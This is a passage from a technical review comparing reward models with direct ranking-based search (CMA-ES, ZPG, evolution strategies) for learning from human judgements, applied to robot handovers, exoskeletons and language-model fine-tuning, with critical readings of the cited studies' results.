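A ranking of five implies ten comparisons, but they aren't independent. Tang and colleagues used the same robots to test ZO-RankSGD against an algorithm that uses independent comparisons. Ranking five worked better than four independent comparisons and worse than ten, which fits the limit of 6.9 bits of information in a ranking of five.

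In a separate test on mathematical functions, random noise was added to the values before they were ranked. ZO-RankSGD performed about as well as the method that used the noisy values directly, and did better on the Rosenbrock function.

Tang and colleagues also tried human rankings, though not to train a policy. They used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that turns random numbers into a picture. The search adjusted 576 of these numbers while the researchers ranked the resulting images. After 10 to 20 rounds with six images each, hands and other details looked more realistic in the examples they show. These rankings were enough to improve images that were already good, but far too few to find the best setting of the 576 numbers. The evidence is weak because the researchers ranked the images themselves and chose which examples to print.

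### A direct contest with a reward model

None of these tests included a reward model. Zhang and Ying did include one when they tested their gradient method, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. Its judges vote on $N$ pairs of rollouts from the current policy and a randomly shifted one. If the shift has length $\rho$ and direction $v$, and the shifted policy wins a share $p_n$ of the votes on pair $n$, the gradient estimate is

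$$\hat g = \frac{d}{\rho} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sigma^{-1}(p_n) \right) v$$

The inverse link function $\sigma^{-1}$ converts a share of votes back into a difference in reward. A unanimous vote would give an infinite difference, so the algorithm caps the share. The cap in the experiments is 99.9%, which corresponds to a difference of 6.9 under Bradley-Terry.

The number of judgements that Zhang and Ying prove sufficient is of order

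$$\frac{d^8 H^3}{\varepsilon^5} \log \frac{d}{\varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable squared length of the remaining gradient. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies this by at least 256. The bound says how many judgements are enough, not how many are necessary, and the experiments used far fewer.

The test used a five-by-five grid. About half the squares held a random reward, which could be negative. The agent made 20 moves, and a disturbance reversed each move with probability 0.4. The policy had 100 parameters, one for each of four moves on each of 25 squares. The table gives the average returns of the final policies, each with a margin of 0.08 to 0.10.

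| Method | Bradley-Terry judges, 1,000 per pair | Weibull judges, 1,000 per pair | Weibull judges, 100 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG that shifts some parameters at a time | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online direct preference optimisation | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

With Bradley-Terry judges, ZPG scored 1.94 ± 0.09 and the reward model with PPO scored 1.80 ± 0.09, so the intervals overlap. The intervals come from evaluating the final policies repeatedly, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The gap is wider with Weibull judges, whose choices depend partly on the order they see the rollouts in. But ZPG used the correct link function for these judges, while the reward model still assumed Bradley-Terry.

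Zhang and Ying also tested the two methods under different conditions. They say they gave every method the same number of judgements, but the settings they list give the reward model only half as many pairs as ZPG. All of the reward model's pairs came from a random policy. PPO also had a KL penalty, while ZPG did not.

The biggest limitation of this comparison is that judgements were almost unlimited, so it can't show which method needs fewer. For each ZPG update, 1,000 simulated judges each compared 1,000 pairs, and there were 1,000 updates, for a total of a billion judgements. At four seconds each, these would take one person about 127 years without a break. Even half as many should be ample for a reward model that assigns scores on a grid with 25 squares.

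ZPG probably didn't need so many judgements either. With 100 judges per pair instead of 1,000, its return fell only from 2.13 to 2.02, although it fluctuated more during training. ZPG uses so many judgements in large part because it tests only one direction at each update. A million judgements measure the slope in that direction precisely, but the policy has 100 parameters, so one direction accounts on average for only 1% of the gradient's squared length. Ranking several shifted policies tests several directions at once.

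Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of judgements may limit the method's practical use. They suggest replacing people with AI judges, or using momentum, which would carry some information from old judgements into later updates.

### When the reward is simpler than the policy

The strongest theoretical argument for a reward model is that a simple reward can guide a complicated policy. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* by connecting an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to a human judge through a program that supplies the rewards.

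The program keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the learning algorithm needs a reward for a rollout, the program checks whether these functions give nearly the same difference in reward between that rollout and a fixed reference rollout. If they do, it returns that difference without asking the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the two rollouts many times, and the program converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and removes the functions that fit poorly.

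The number of comparisons is at most of order

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $d_R$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions, roughly by how many surprising observations can occur before the data identify the right one. For a weighted sum of $k$ features, it is about $k$. The learning algorithm can tolerate an error of $g$ in the rewards, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in reward.

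This bound doesn't depend on how many rollouts the learning algorithm needs. If the algorithm needs a million rollouts instead of a thousand and tolerates the same error, the judge doesn't have to make more judgements. The algorithm also needs no more rollouts than it would with a true reward.

A grid with 25 squares and four moves has 100 pairs of square and move. If judges compare single moves, the bound given by Wang and colleagues grows with the square of this number, which is 10,000. The ZPG bound contains its eighth power, $10^{16}$. The two bounds aren't directly comparable, because one concerns the gap to the best policy and the other the length of the gradient, and neither predicts the results of a real experiment well. For example, with a Bradley-Terry judge and returns that can differ by 20, $1/\alpha^2$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$, because the judge almost always picks a much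 better rollout, and its answers then provide little information about the size of the difference.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the initial set of functions and that the link function is known. It also relies on consulting the judge during policy training. Wang and colleagues point out that fitting the whole reward beforehand requires rollouts that cover the relevant behaviour, and finding those can be as hard as the original learning problem.

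Rankings might reduce the work further. Under the Plackett-Luce model, ranking $K$ rollouts made up of copies of the same two rollouts can provide $K/2$ independent comparisons between them. Wang and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because a person is unlikely to judge identical copies independently.

### Reward models that need fewer labels

Researchers working on reward models have recently tried to collect labels (recorded judgements) only where they are most useful. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report the largest reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their algorithm updates both the reward model and a Gemma language model as people's choices arrive. The reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty helps the algorithm select informative comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched a conventional method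 trained on 200,000 labels collected in advance. Asghari and colleagues expect, by extrapolation, a thousandfold reduction with a million labels.

Cercola and colleagues estimate uncertainty only in the last layer of the reward model, which keeps the calculation cheap. Their method picks a response that is likely to be the best and pairs it with either a strong rival or one for which the outcome is uncertain. In a test with a small language model, another reward model played the part of the human judge:

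| Comparisons used for training | Ordinary selection | Best version of active selection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% |

The percentages show how often the trained reward model agreed with the judge on new pairs. The second row comes from a single run, and ordinary selection got slightly worse with more data, so chance may explain part of the gap. Cercola and colleagues didn't test whether the more accurate reward model led to a better policy.

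In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) use optimal experimental design to choose batches of comparisons. This statistical method selects the measurements that should narrow an estimate the most. They prove that the resulting policy approaches the best one. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves a bound on the number of labels, and this bound can be lower when the problem is easy.

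Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of human judgements needed. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) starts with a rough hand-written reward and learns only a correction to it. Five volunteers gave 400 answers in total to help a simulated robot learn to open a window. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, a method that learns the whole reward from comparisons. However, the volunteers could see each clip's numerical reward on screen, which may have made their answers more consistent than usual.

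Counts of human labels often leave out the help a method starts with. *UBP2* (2026) lists methods that begin with stored experience, human demonstrations or a reward model from similar tasks. Its own method starts with none of these and learns both the reward and the environment's dynamics from scratch.

These studies show that reward models can learn from far fewer labels than they once needed. But they mostly compare one reward model with another, so they don't measure the advantage over a good direct search.

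### Parameters, features and reuse

Which approach needs fewer judgements depends first on whether the policy or the reward is harder to describe. Suppose the handover robot's policy were a neural network with 6,000 parameters, but the person still cared only about speed and height. With direct search, even on a perfectly round bowl with error-free rankings, the person would have to rank about 56,000 rollouts to cut the distance to the best policy by a factor of ten, at Hansen's best rate for CMA-ES. A linear reward model would have only two weights. If the person followed the Bradley-Terry model with the weights fitted earlier, 100 comparisons of random handovers would typically determine the direction of the preference to within about eight degrees. The network would still need many rollouts to learn from that reward, but the person wouldn't have to watch them.

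In other cases, direct search can need fewer judgements. If the policy has two parameters and the reward model works from camera images, the reward model must learn which of thousands of pixels matter before its scores are useful, while CMA-ES has only two numbers to adjust.

Good features make the reward easy to learn, but more judgements can't make up for a missing feature. A reward model that receives only the speed of each handover can't learn that the person also dislikes a low hand. Direct search needs no list of features, because the person's ranking already reflects everything they noticed.

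The reward model has an advantage if the designer later replaces the policy or trains several versions of it, because the model can be reused as long as the new behaviour resembles what people have judged. If the designer trains only a single small policy, what the model has learned from earlier judgements helps only within that one training run.

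## Which works better when one person teaches one robot?

Someone teaching a robot to hand over a cup will rank a few dozen handovers at most. The robot often has only one small policy to learn, so a reward model loses much of its advantage. The person also has to take part in every bad handover, so the robot's behaviour during teaching matters as well as the final result.

Dennler and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which rollouts to show a person who is teaching one robot. One estimates the person's reward and picks the rollouts whose ranking should improve that estimate most. The other uses CMA-ES. In simulations, the first method learned preferences slightly more accurately with four or eight dimensions, while CMA-ES did better with 16 or 32. Real users preferred a modified version, CMA-ES-IG, to both.

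### Choosing the most informative question

The model-based method uses a linear reward, as in the handover example: $R(\xi) = w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the features of rollout $\xi$. It keeps a probability distribution $b(w)$ over the possible weights. When the person ranks a set of rollouts $Q$, Bayes' rule gives more probability to the weights that made this ranking likely under the Plackett-Luce model:

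$$b_{\text{new}}(w) \propto b(w)\, P(\text{ranking} \mid Q, w)$$

The next set of rollouts is the one with the highest information gain:

$$I(Q) = H(\text{ranking} \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[ H(\text{ranking} \mid Q, w) \big]$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. $H(\text{ranking} \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about how the person will rank the set, given the current estimate. The expectation is the uncertainty that would remain even if the weights were known, because people don't always choose consistently.

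Suppose the person may care mainly about speed or mainly about height, and that both are equally likely. Three possible pairs of handovers would then be worth very different amounts:

| Pair | Chance of choosing the first if speed matters | Chance of choosing the first if height matters | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and low, or slow and high | 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| Fast and high, or slow and low | 90% | 90% | 0 |
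| Two nearly identical handovers | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Information gain therefore usefully rules out near-duplicates, but it also rules out the fast, high handover that either kind of person would probably like, because the result of that comparison is too easy to predict.

### Why the handovers may not seem to improve

The same problem remains as the estimate improves. A ranking is hardest to predict when all the candidates have the same estimated reward, and the person answers most consistently when the candidates are far apart in feature space.

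Suppose the estimated weights have settled at those from the earlier handover example, 1.06 for speed and 0.50 for height, and that every handover must lie within one unit of the default. The best handover is then (0.90, 0.43), with a reward of 1.17. The two handovers that are furthest apart with equal estimated rewards are (0.43, −0.90) and (−0.43, 0.90), both with a reward of zero. The person would see one fast, low handover and one slow, high handover, neither better than the default. The robot could perform the best handover at any time, but the person couldn't tell this from the questions.

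Dennler and colleagues expect such sets to be easy to rank because the rollouts look different. But two handovers can look very different and still be hard to choose between because the person likes both equally, as is the case in this example if the estimate is right.

### Why CMA-ES candidates look alike

CMA-ES has the opposite problem. Its candidates improve as the sampling distribution moves, but they become more alike as it narrows. With the same weights and a round distribution with $\sigma = 1$, two handovers differ in reward by about 1.3 on average. At that difference, a Bradley-Terry judge picks the better handover 79% of the time. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the average difference is 0.13, and at that difference the judge picks the better one only 53% of the time.

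The update gives an unreliable ranking as much influence as a reliable one. This does little harm if the search has narrowed around a good handover, since all the candidates are then nearly as good. If it has narrowed around a mediocre one, the person's answers give little guidance on where to search next.

Dennler and colleagues' solution is CMA-ES-IG (CMA-ES with information gain). It draws many samples from the CMA-ES distribution, groups them into as many clusters as there are candidates to rank, and shows the person the centre of each cluster. The ranking then updates the distribution as in standard CMA-ES. Because each centre is an average, this mostly prevents near-duplicates rather than pushing the candidates further out. Despite its name, the 2026 version never calculates information gain. It also fits a reward estimate but doesn't use it to choose candidates.

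### One hundred simulated users

Dennler and colleagues tested the three methods on 100 simulated users, each with randomly chosen weights. Each user ranked four rollouts at a time, 30 times per method, making random mistakes as the Plackett-Luce model predicts.

They measured regret, which is the reward lost by choosing the rollout with the highest estimated score instead of the user's true favourite. They also measured quality, the average true reward of the four rollouts the user had to rank. The table gives averages over all 30 rankings, so methods that learn early score better.

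| Dimensions | Regret, information gain | Regret, CMA-ES | Regret, CMA-ES-IG | Quality, information gain | Quality, CMA-ES | Quality, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.157 | 0.265 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.332 | 0.413 | 0.492 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.243 | 0.995 | 0.759 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2.115 | 1.876 | 1.453 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. With four dimensions, the difference in regret between information gain and CMA-ES wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.18), although the weights learned with information gain were significantly closer in direction to the true weights. With 32 dimensions, CMA-ES-IG had significantly lower regret than the other two methods, but the difference between information gain and CMA-ES was again not significant (p = 0.10).

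It is also uncertain whether CMA-ES or CMA-ES-IG has lower regret with eight dimensions. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reported a regret of 0.479 for CMA-ES and 0.393 for CMA-ES-IG, but in the later result CMA-ES had the lower regret.

As in Tang and colleagues' tests, CMA-ES had fewer candidates per ranking than its default, which is 8 to 14 for these problems.

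The methods differ much more clearly in quality scores. The rollouts that information gain showed users had an average reward of zero throughout, even with four dimensions, where its estimate was the most accurate. CMA-ES-IG had significantly higher quality than CMA-ES in every case.

Information gain also took longer to choose each set, at 0.4 seconds with four dimensions, 2.3 with 16 and 6.3 with 32. CMA-ES took at most 0.2 milliseconds, and CMA-ES-IG took about five milliseconds. For a robot whose handovers last nine seconds each, a 0.4-second delay hardly matters, but a six-second delay before every set would be noticeable.

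### Four simulated robot tasks

Dennler and colleagues then tried the methods on tasks with more realistic features. Each task had four dimensions, and the program replaced every proposed point with the nearest behaviour from an existing collection.

| Task | Source of the four features | Regret, information gain | Regret, CMA-ES | Regret, CMA-ES-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | A neural network with random weights | 0.019 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
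| Driving near another car | A neural network trained to compress driving data | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| Designing a robot's face | Four adjustable facial features | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Choosing a robot's voice | A statistical summary of 512 voice measurements | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.082 |

Information gain was the most accurate on all four, usually by a small margin. Its candidates again averaged almost zero reward, compared with 0.38 to 0.58 for CMA-ES and 0.47 to 0.66 for CMA-ES-IG.

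Dennler and colleagues conclude that CMA-ES-IG was never more than 0.03 less accurate than the other methods. They report a gap of 0.082 for the voice task, which contradicts this, but an appendix gives the same gap as 0.03.

### What the accuracy scores measure

All three methods used the same Bayesian estimate of the user's reward, including CMA-ES, which doesn't need one. The regret scores therefore mainly show which method picks the most useful rollouts to rank, and are much weaker evidence about whether a reward model is worth learning. To test that, Dennler and colleagues could have compared the final CMA-ES mean with the rollout that the fitted reward scored highest.

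Quality is closer to a test of direct search, because it measures what CMA-ES produced without help from the estimate. But it is unfair to the model-based method, which could stop asking questions at any point and switch to the behaviour it predicts is best.

The simulated users also suited the estimate unusually well, because their rewards were linear and their mistakes followed the model assumed in the Bayesian update. A real person might like speed only up to a point, or become careless after the tenth ranking.

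### Fourteen people and two robots

The 2024 paper by Dennler and colleagues also describes a study with 14 participants aged 19 to 32. The participants taught a JACO robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and taught Blossom, a small tabletop robot, to make happy, sad and angry gestures. Neural networks had already compressed 1,000 recorded handovers into four dimensions and 1,500 gestures into six, so the participants were choosing among existing movements rather than training a robot from scratch.

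Each participant used all three methods on both robots, for five minutes at a time, without being told the methods' names. They ranked movements in sets of three. Watching three nine-second handovers takes 27 seconds, so even someone who needed no time to think could have ranked only about 11 sets in five minutes, far fewer than the 30 in the simulations.

| Measure | Information gain | CMA-ES | CMA-ES-IG |
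|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, 0 to 8 | 5.13 | 4.87 | 5.50 |
| How much the robot seemed to adapt, 0 to 8 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 5.18 |
| Overall rank, 0 (worst) to 2 (best) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 1.48 |

Participants found CMA-ES-IG significantly easier to use than CMA-ES and thought it adapted significantly more than either CMA-ES or information gain. They also ranked it significantly higher overall. Of the two original methods, information gain was rated slightly easier to use and CMA-ES slightly more adaptive. This fits their expected weaknesses, but the differences are small for a study of 14 people.

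The 2026 paper by Dennler and colleagues reports the same study, with the same participants and scores, so it doesn't add independent evidence. The study measured how people felt about teaching, not whether the robot ended up with the handover they wanted. In every condition, including CMA-ES, participants could also press a button to see the movement that the fitted reward scored highest.

### Exoskeletons and artificial legs

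Exoskeletons, motorised braces that help people walk, provide more evidence from real users. Their controllers often have only a few settings, such as the timing and strength of a push at the ankle. But a person has to walk with each setting to test it, which is slow and tiring.

Most studies that tune wearable robots with CMA-ES rank settings by measured effort, not by the wearer's opinion. *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle* estimated a person's energy use after two minutes of walking with each setting, and CMA-ES used the resulting ranking. *Reducing the energy cost of walking with low assistance levels* tuned a soft suit that helps lift the legs. The search found different settings for each of the eight participants, with peak forces from 67 to 127 newtons.

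To avoid the slow breathing measurements that such studies require, Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues trained a model in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (2022). It learned from about 3,600 earlier walking conditions to predict from ankle movements which of two exoskeleton settings takes less energy. CMA-ES used these predictions to rank settings, and found nearly the same ones as with breathing measurements in a quarter of the time. The wearer didn't have to judge anything, because the model had learned from earlier experiments.

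*Human-in-the-loop optimisation in robot-assisted gait training* (Christou, Sochopoulos et al., 2025) used CMA-ES to adjust how stiffly an exoskeleton guided the hip and knee of one leg. The score combined how closely the person followed a target movement, how much the exoskeleton intervened and how stiff it was.

Comfort is harder to measure, so other researchers ask the wearer. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) asked people to compare pairs of gaits and suggest improvements. In *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020) extended the method to more parameters by searching along one line at a time.

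Two other studies used preferential Bayesian optimisation to choose the pairs. *A Sample-Efficient Black-Box Optimizer to Train Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Thatte, Duan and Geyer, 2017) tuned a powered artificial leg, which seven able-bodied people wore with a modified knee brace. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tuned a hip exoskeleton for five healthy people.

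| Study | What ranked the settings | Search method | Parameters | Time per person | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slade and colleagues | Learned model of effort | CMA-ES | 4 | 32 minutes | Less energy used than with standard assistance |
| Christou and colleagues | Measured performance | CMA-ES | 2 | 70 minutes over two days | No measurable benefit |
| Thatte and colleagues | Wearer | Bayesian | 3 | 50 comparisons, about 17 minutes of walking | Median score of 4 out of 5 |
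| Liu and colleagues | Wearer | Bayesian | 6 | 20 comparisons, about 21 minutes with final checks | Wearers chose the tuned setting over a random one 90.7% of the time |

These results don't show which search method is better, because the devices, goals and judges all differed, but either method can tune a handful of parameters within about half an hour. In a separate outdoor test by Slade and colleagues, an hour of tuning let people walk 9% faster than in normal shoes and use 17% less energy over the same distance.

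In the study by Christou and colleagues, CMA-ES appeared to converge on a different exoskeleton stiffness for each of the six participants, but in the final tests they performed no better with that stiffness than with the standard one. They performed better with every setting on the second day, probably because they were learning to use the exoskeleton. This learning also affects the search, since a setting may score better only because the person tried it later.

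Thatte and colleagues found that similar candidates can be a problem for model-based methods too. They compared their method, which accounts for close settings being hard to tell apart, with expected improvement, a standard Bayesian rule that doesn't. With expected improvement, people often had to compare neighbouring settings, and the final choices got a median score of only 3.

They also tried pairs spread randomly across the range of settings. The final choices had a median score of 4, the same as with the more careful method, but a lower mean, 3.5 instead of 4.0. With three parameters and 50 comparisons, fitting a model to the answers was apparently enough to find a good setting most of the time, even when the pairs were random.

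Liu and colleagues used far fewer comparisons for twice as many parameters. Twenty comparisons carry at most 20 bits, or about 3.3 bits per parameter, enough to narrow each parameter to about a tenth of its range. Their 90.7% success rate against random settings is therefore plausible, but beating a random setting is an easy test. Wearers were less likely to choose the tuned setting when the random one was similar to it. Energy use fell by about 15% compared with walking without the exoskeleton, but only two or three of the participants took part in those tests.

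Liu and colleagues cite *Simulating human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance to compare optimization algorithm performance* as evidence that Bayesian optimisation tunes exoskeletons better than CMA-ES does. That study simulated measurements of energy use. Bayesian optimisation can use the measured values, while CMA-ES uses only their order, so the advantage of Bayesian optimisation may be smaller when a person gives only rankings.

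*User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023) used parts of both approaches to tune four settings. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, an evolutionary algorithm created variations on settings that earlier users had liked, and a neural network trained on those users' data ranked the variations. The wearer then compared the suggestions with their previous choice. Liu and colleagues list the method as needing data from other people and 50 rounds, compared with 20 rounds for theirs.

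## Which makes better use of many machines or many raters at once?

A person can wear only one exoskeleton at a time, so a tuning program has to test its settings one after another. But simulated robots and language models can run in thousands of copies at once. Evolution strategies can use most of these copies at the same time, because testing one candidate in a population doesn't depend on another candidate's result.

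### Seeds and scores

At OpenAI, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a strategy simpler than CMA-ES. Its sampling distribution stays round and keeps a fixed size, and only the mean $\theta$ moves:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

Worker $i$, one of $n$ processors, adds the random shift $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the policy's parameters, runs a rollout and gets the return $F_i$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the step size.

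A computer generates random numbers from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. If all workers know each other's seeds, each can reconstruct every shift, so they need to exchange only their returns. Each worker then calculates the same update. A seed and a return take eight bytes, while the full gradient of a policy with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

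Salimans and colleagues replaced the returns with their ranks before each update, so a judge's ranking would have worked just as well. CMA-ES can use the same method if every worker also recalculates the step size and covariance matrix.

With evolution strategies, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and 10 minutes on 80 machines with 1,440 cores. On Atari, training took about an hour per game on 720 processors. The resulting policies did better on 23 games and worse on 28 than the published results of A3C, a gradient method that trained for a day.

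The evolution strategy achieved this speed despite learning less from each rollout. It needed three to ten times as much data to match A3C on most games. Skipping backpropagation, the backward pass that calculates a network's gradients, partly made up for this by cutting the computation per rollout by about two-thirds.

Workers also sit idle when some rollouts last much longer than others, because the update needs every return. Salimans and colleagues therefore capped rollout length. A cap at twice the average length keeps the processors busy at least half the time.

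### Evolution strategies for language models

Several groups applied evolution strategies to language models in 2025. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), for example, Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of models with billions of parameters. Seeds solve the storage problem at this scale too. *DART-ES* (2026) describes a program that keeps only a seed and a reward for each candidate and regenerates the weight changes one layer at a time.

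Speed is harder, because a graphics processor (GPU) works most efficiently when many inputs pass through the same weight matrix, and each candidate has different weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues solve this with a method called EGGROLL. In its simplest form, it changes a weight matrix $W$ only by the product of two random vectors, $a b^\top$. For an input $u$, the candidate's output is

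$$(W + \sigma a b^\top)\, u = W u + \sigma\, (b^\top u)\, a$$

The GPU can multiply every candidate's input by the same $W$ in one operation and then add a correction for each candidate, which takes little extra compute. This runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary text generation. The combined update can be more complex than any single candidate's change because it adds up the changes from many candidates.

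With eight GPUs and a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model, EGGROLL could generate 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems at once, compared with 256 for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and it achieved higher accuracy. RWKV needs unusually little memory per answer, which favours large populations. With Qwen, a more conventional model, the two methods performed about equally well.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576 on a single GPU. With the largest population, the model made better predictions than a gradient-trained model given the same amount of data per step, but training it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

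Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that the simple changes add only 0.098% to the sampling variance for matrices 4,096 numbers wide, if the reward changes roughly linearly with the weights. They also evaluated each random direction once instead of twice. With equal training time, this improved the results in 11 of 14 tests and made none significantly worse.

### CMA-ES on two thousand numbers

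CMA-ES can't store a covariance matrix for billions of parameters, so Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, reduce what it has to search. Their method starts with supervised fine-tuning of low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to it. Singular value decomposition then splits each thin matrix $M$ into directions and strengths:

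$$M = U S V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are the directions, and the diagonal of $S$ holds the strengths, or singular values. ESSA freezes the directions and uses CMA-ES to adjust only the strengths. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers. With four adapted matrices per layer, two factors per adapter and eight singular values per factor, the search has $28 \times 4 \times 2 \times 8 = 1{,}792$ parameters.

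In each iteration, every GPU rebuilds one or more candidates from their seeds and runs them on a batch of prompts. A program or a reward model scores the responses, and CMA-ES ranks the candidates by their average score.

Korotyshova and colleagues compared ESSA with gradient methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Programs checked the answers for both. Each method had eight GPUs, with two hours of training for GSM8K and four for IFEval.

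| Method | GSM8K accuracy | IFEval accuracy | Responses scored for IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.3% | 45.1% | none |
| ESSA | 86.7% | 55.5% | 1,764,000 |
| GRPO on adapters | 82.3% | 48.3% | 122,880 |
| Online direct preference optimisation on adapters | 81.8% | 55.9% | 602,112 |
| PPO on adapters | 79.1% | 55.9% | 51,200 |
| GRPO on all parameters | 87.0% | 69.2% | 143,360 |

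On GSM8K, ESSA did best among the methods restricted to adapters, but GRPO on all parameters was far ahead on IFEval. On harder mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, ESSA averaged 44.0% and adapter GRPO averaged 42.5%. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the averages were 44.7% for ESSA and 44.5% for adapter GRPO.

The results were less favourable to ESSA when a learned reward model scored the responses. On HelpSteer2, a data set for training assistants, ESSA raised the average reward from 1.8 to about 2.9, but GRPO reached between 3.1 and 3.2. This doesn't fit the abstract's claim that ESSA matches or exceeds adapter GRPO. On a separate set of safety and helpfulness prompts, GPT-4o preferred each method's responses 12% of the time and called the rest ties.

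### Where the eightfold speed-up comes from

To test scaling, Korotyshova and colleagues measured how long a 32-billion-parameter model took to reach 83.5% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| GPUs | ESSA | GRPO on adapters | ESSA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 206 minutes | 394 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 32 | 111 minutes | 210 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 64 | 31 minutes | 178 minutes | 5.8 times |
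| 128 | 20 minutes | 153 minutes | 7.8 times |

With 128 GPUs, an ESSA step took 236 seconds and a GRPO step took 361. Both spent about 190 seconds generating responses, but ESSA produced 32,768 and GRPO 4,096. GRPO then needed 106 seconds for extra passes through the policy and reference model and 31 seconds to share gradients. ESSA needed 13 seconds to prepare the candidates and update the search distribution.

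Korotyshova and colleagues chose to keep GRPO's batch at 512 prompts with eight responses each. That left each of 128 GPUs only 32 responses to generate, compared with 256 under ESSA. They didn't try larger batches, so the comparison doesn't show how fast GRPO could be on 128 GPUs.

Luck may also explain some of the advantage. Faster steps account for a factor of only 1.5, and the rest comes from needing fewer steps. The published figures imply that ESSA reached the target after 19 updates with 16 GPUs but after only about five with 128, although its settings were the same. ESSA was 3.6 times faster with 64 GPUs than with 32, and doubling the hardware can't explain all of that speedup.

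Another test compared CMA-ES with simpler searches over the same singular values of a 7-billion-parameter model, with equal numbers of evaluations. CMA-ES finished with 86.7% on GSM8K and 70.6% on MATH500. An isotropic evolution strategy reached 89.3% and 73.6%, and augmented random search, which tests random directions and steps towards the better ones, reached 88.4% and 75.4%. GRPO did much worse in the singular-value space, reaching 51.0% on MATH500 at best.

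This fits Hansen's default learning rates, which are very low for searches with 3,584 parameters. With a few hundred iterations at most, the covariance matrix had almost no time to adapt beyond an isotropic distribution. Still, CMA-ES improved fastest at first. After about 2,000 candidates, it scored 73.2% on the mathematics validation problems, compared with 70.2% for the isotropic strategy and 51.6% for augmented random search. Unlike the other two, it also didn't need separate tuning of its initial step size.

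### When a person has to score the responses

In the 128-GPU test, a program scored the 32,768 responses for one update in 0.7 seconds. A person who took ten seconds for each would need 91 hours.

For the whole IFEval run, ESSA's 1,764,000 reward queries would take 4,900 hours, compared with 341 hours for adapter GRPO. PPO, which was about as accurate as ESSA, would need 142 hours.

These totals cover complete runs, not the time to reach a particular accuracy. ESSA nearly reached its final IFEval accuracy in the first of its four hours, so stopping there might have reduced the judging to about 1,225 hours. The ratio also varies by task. In one GSM8K comparison, ESSA used 201,600 queries and GRPO used 204,800. Korotyshova and colleagues acknowledge that time-consuming reward evaluations could cancel out ESSA's speed advantage, and human ratings are very time-consuming.

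A designer could save time by showing people fewer responses. On IFEval, ESSA ranked 24 candidates by their average score on 500 prompts, which gives 12,000 responses per iteration. With 20 prompts, there would be only 480 responses, which would take 80 minutes to judge, but the ranking would be noisier.

The 341 hours for GRPO don't include any time saved by a reward model either, because that figure is based on a person scoring every response. Both methods would have to wait for people at every update.

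### Waiting for the last answer

With 100 raters working at once, the 4,900 hours drop to 49, or 20 minutes for each of ESSA's 147 iterations. But CMA-ES can't draw the next candidates until it has ranked the current ones. If the raters judge one batch a day, the search takes 147 days however many raters there are.

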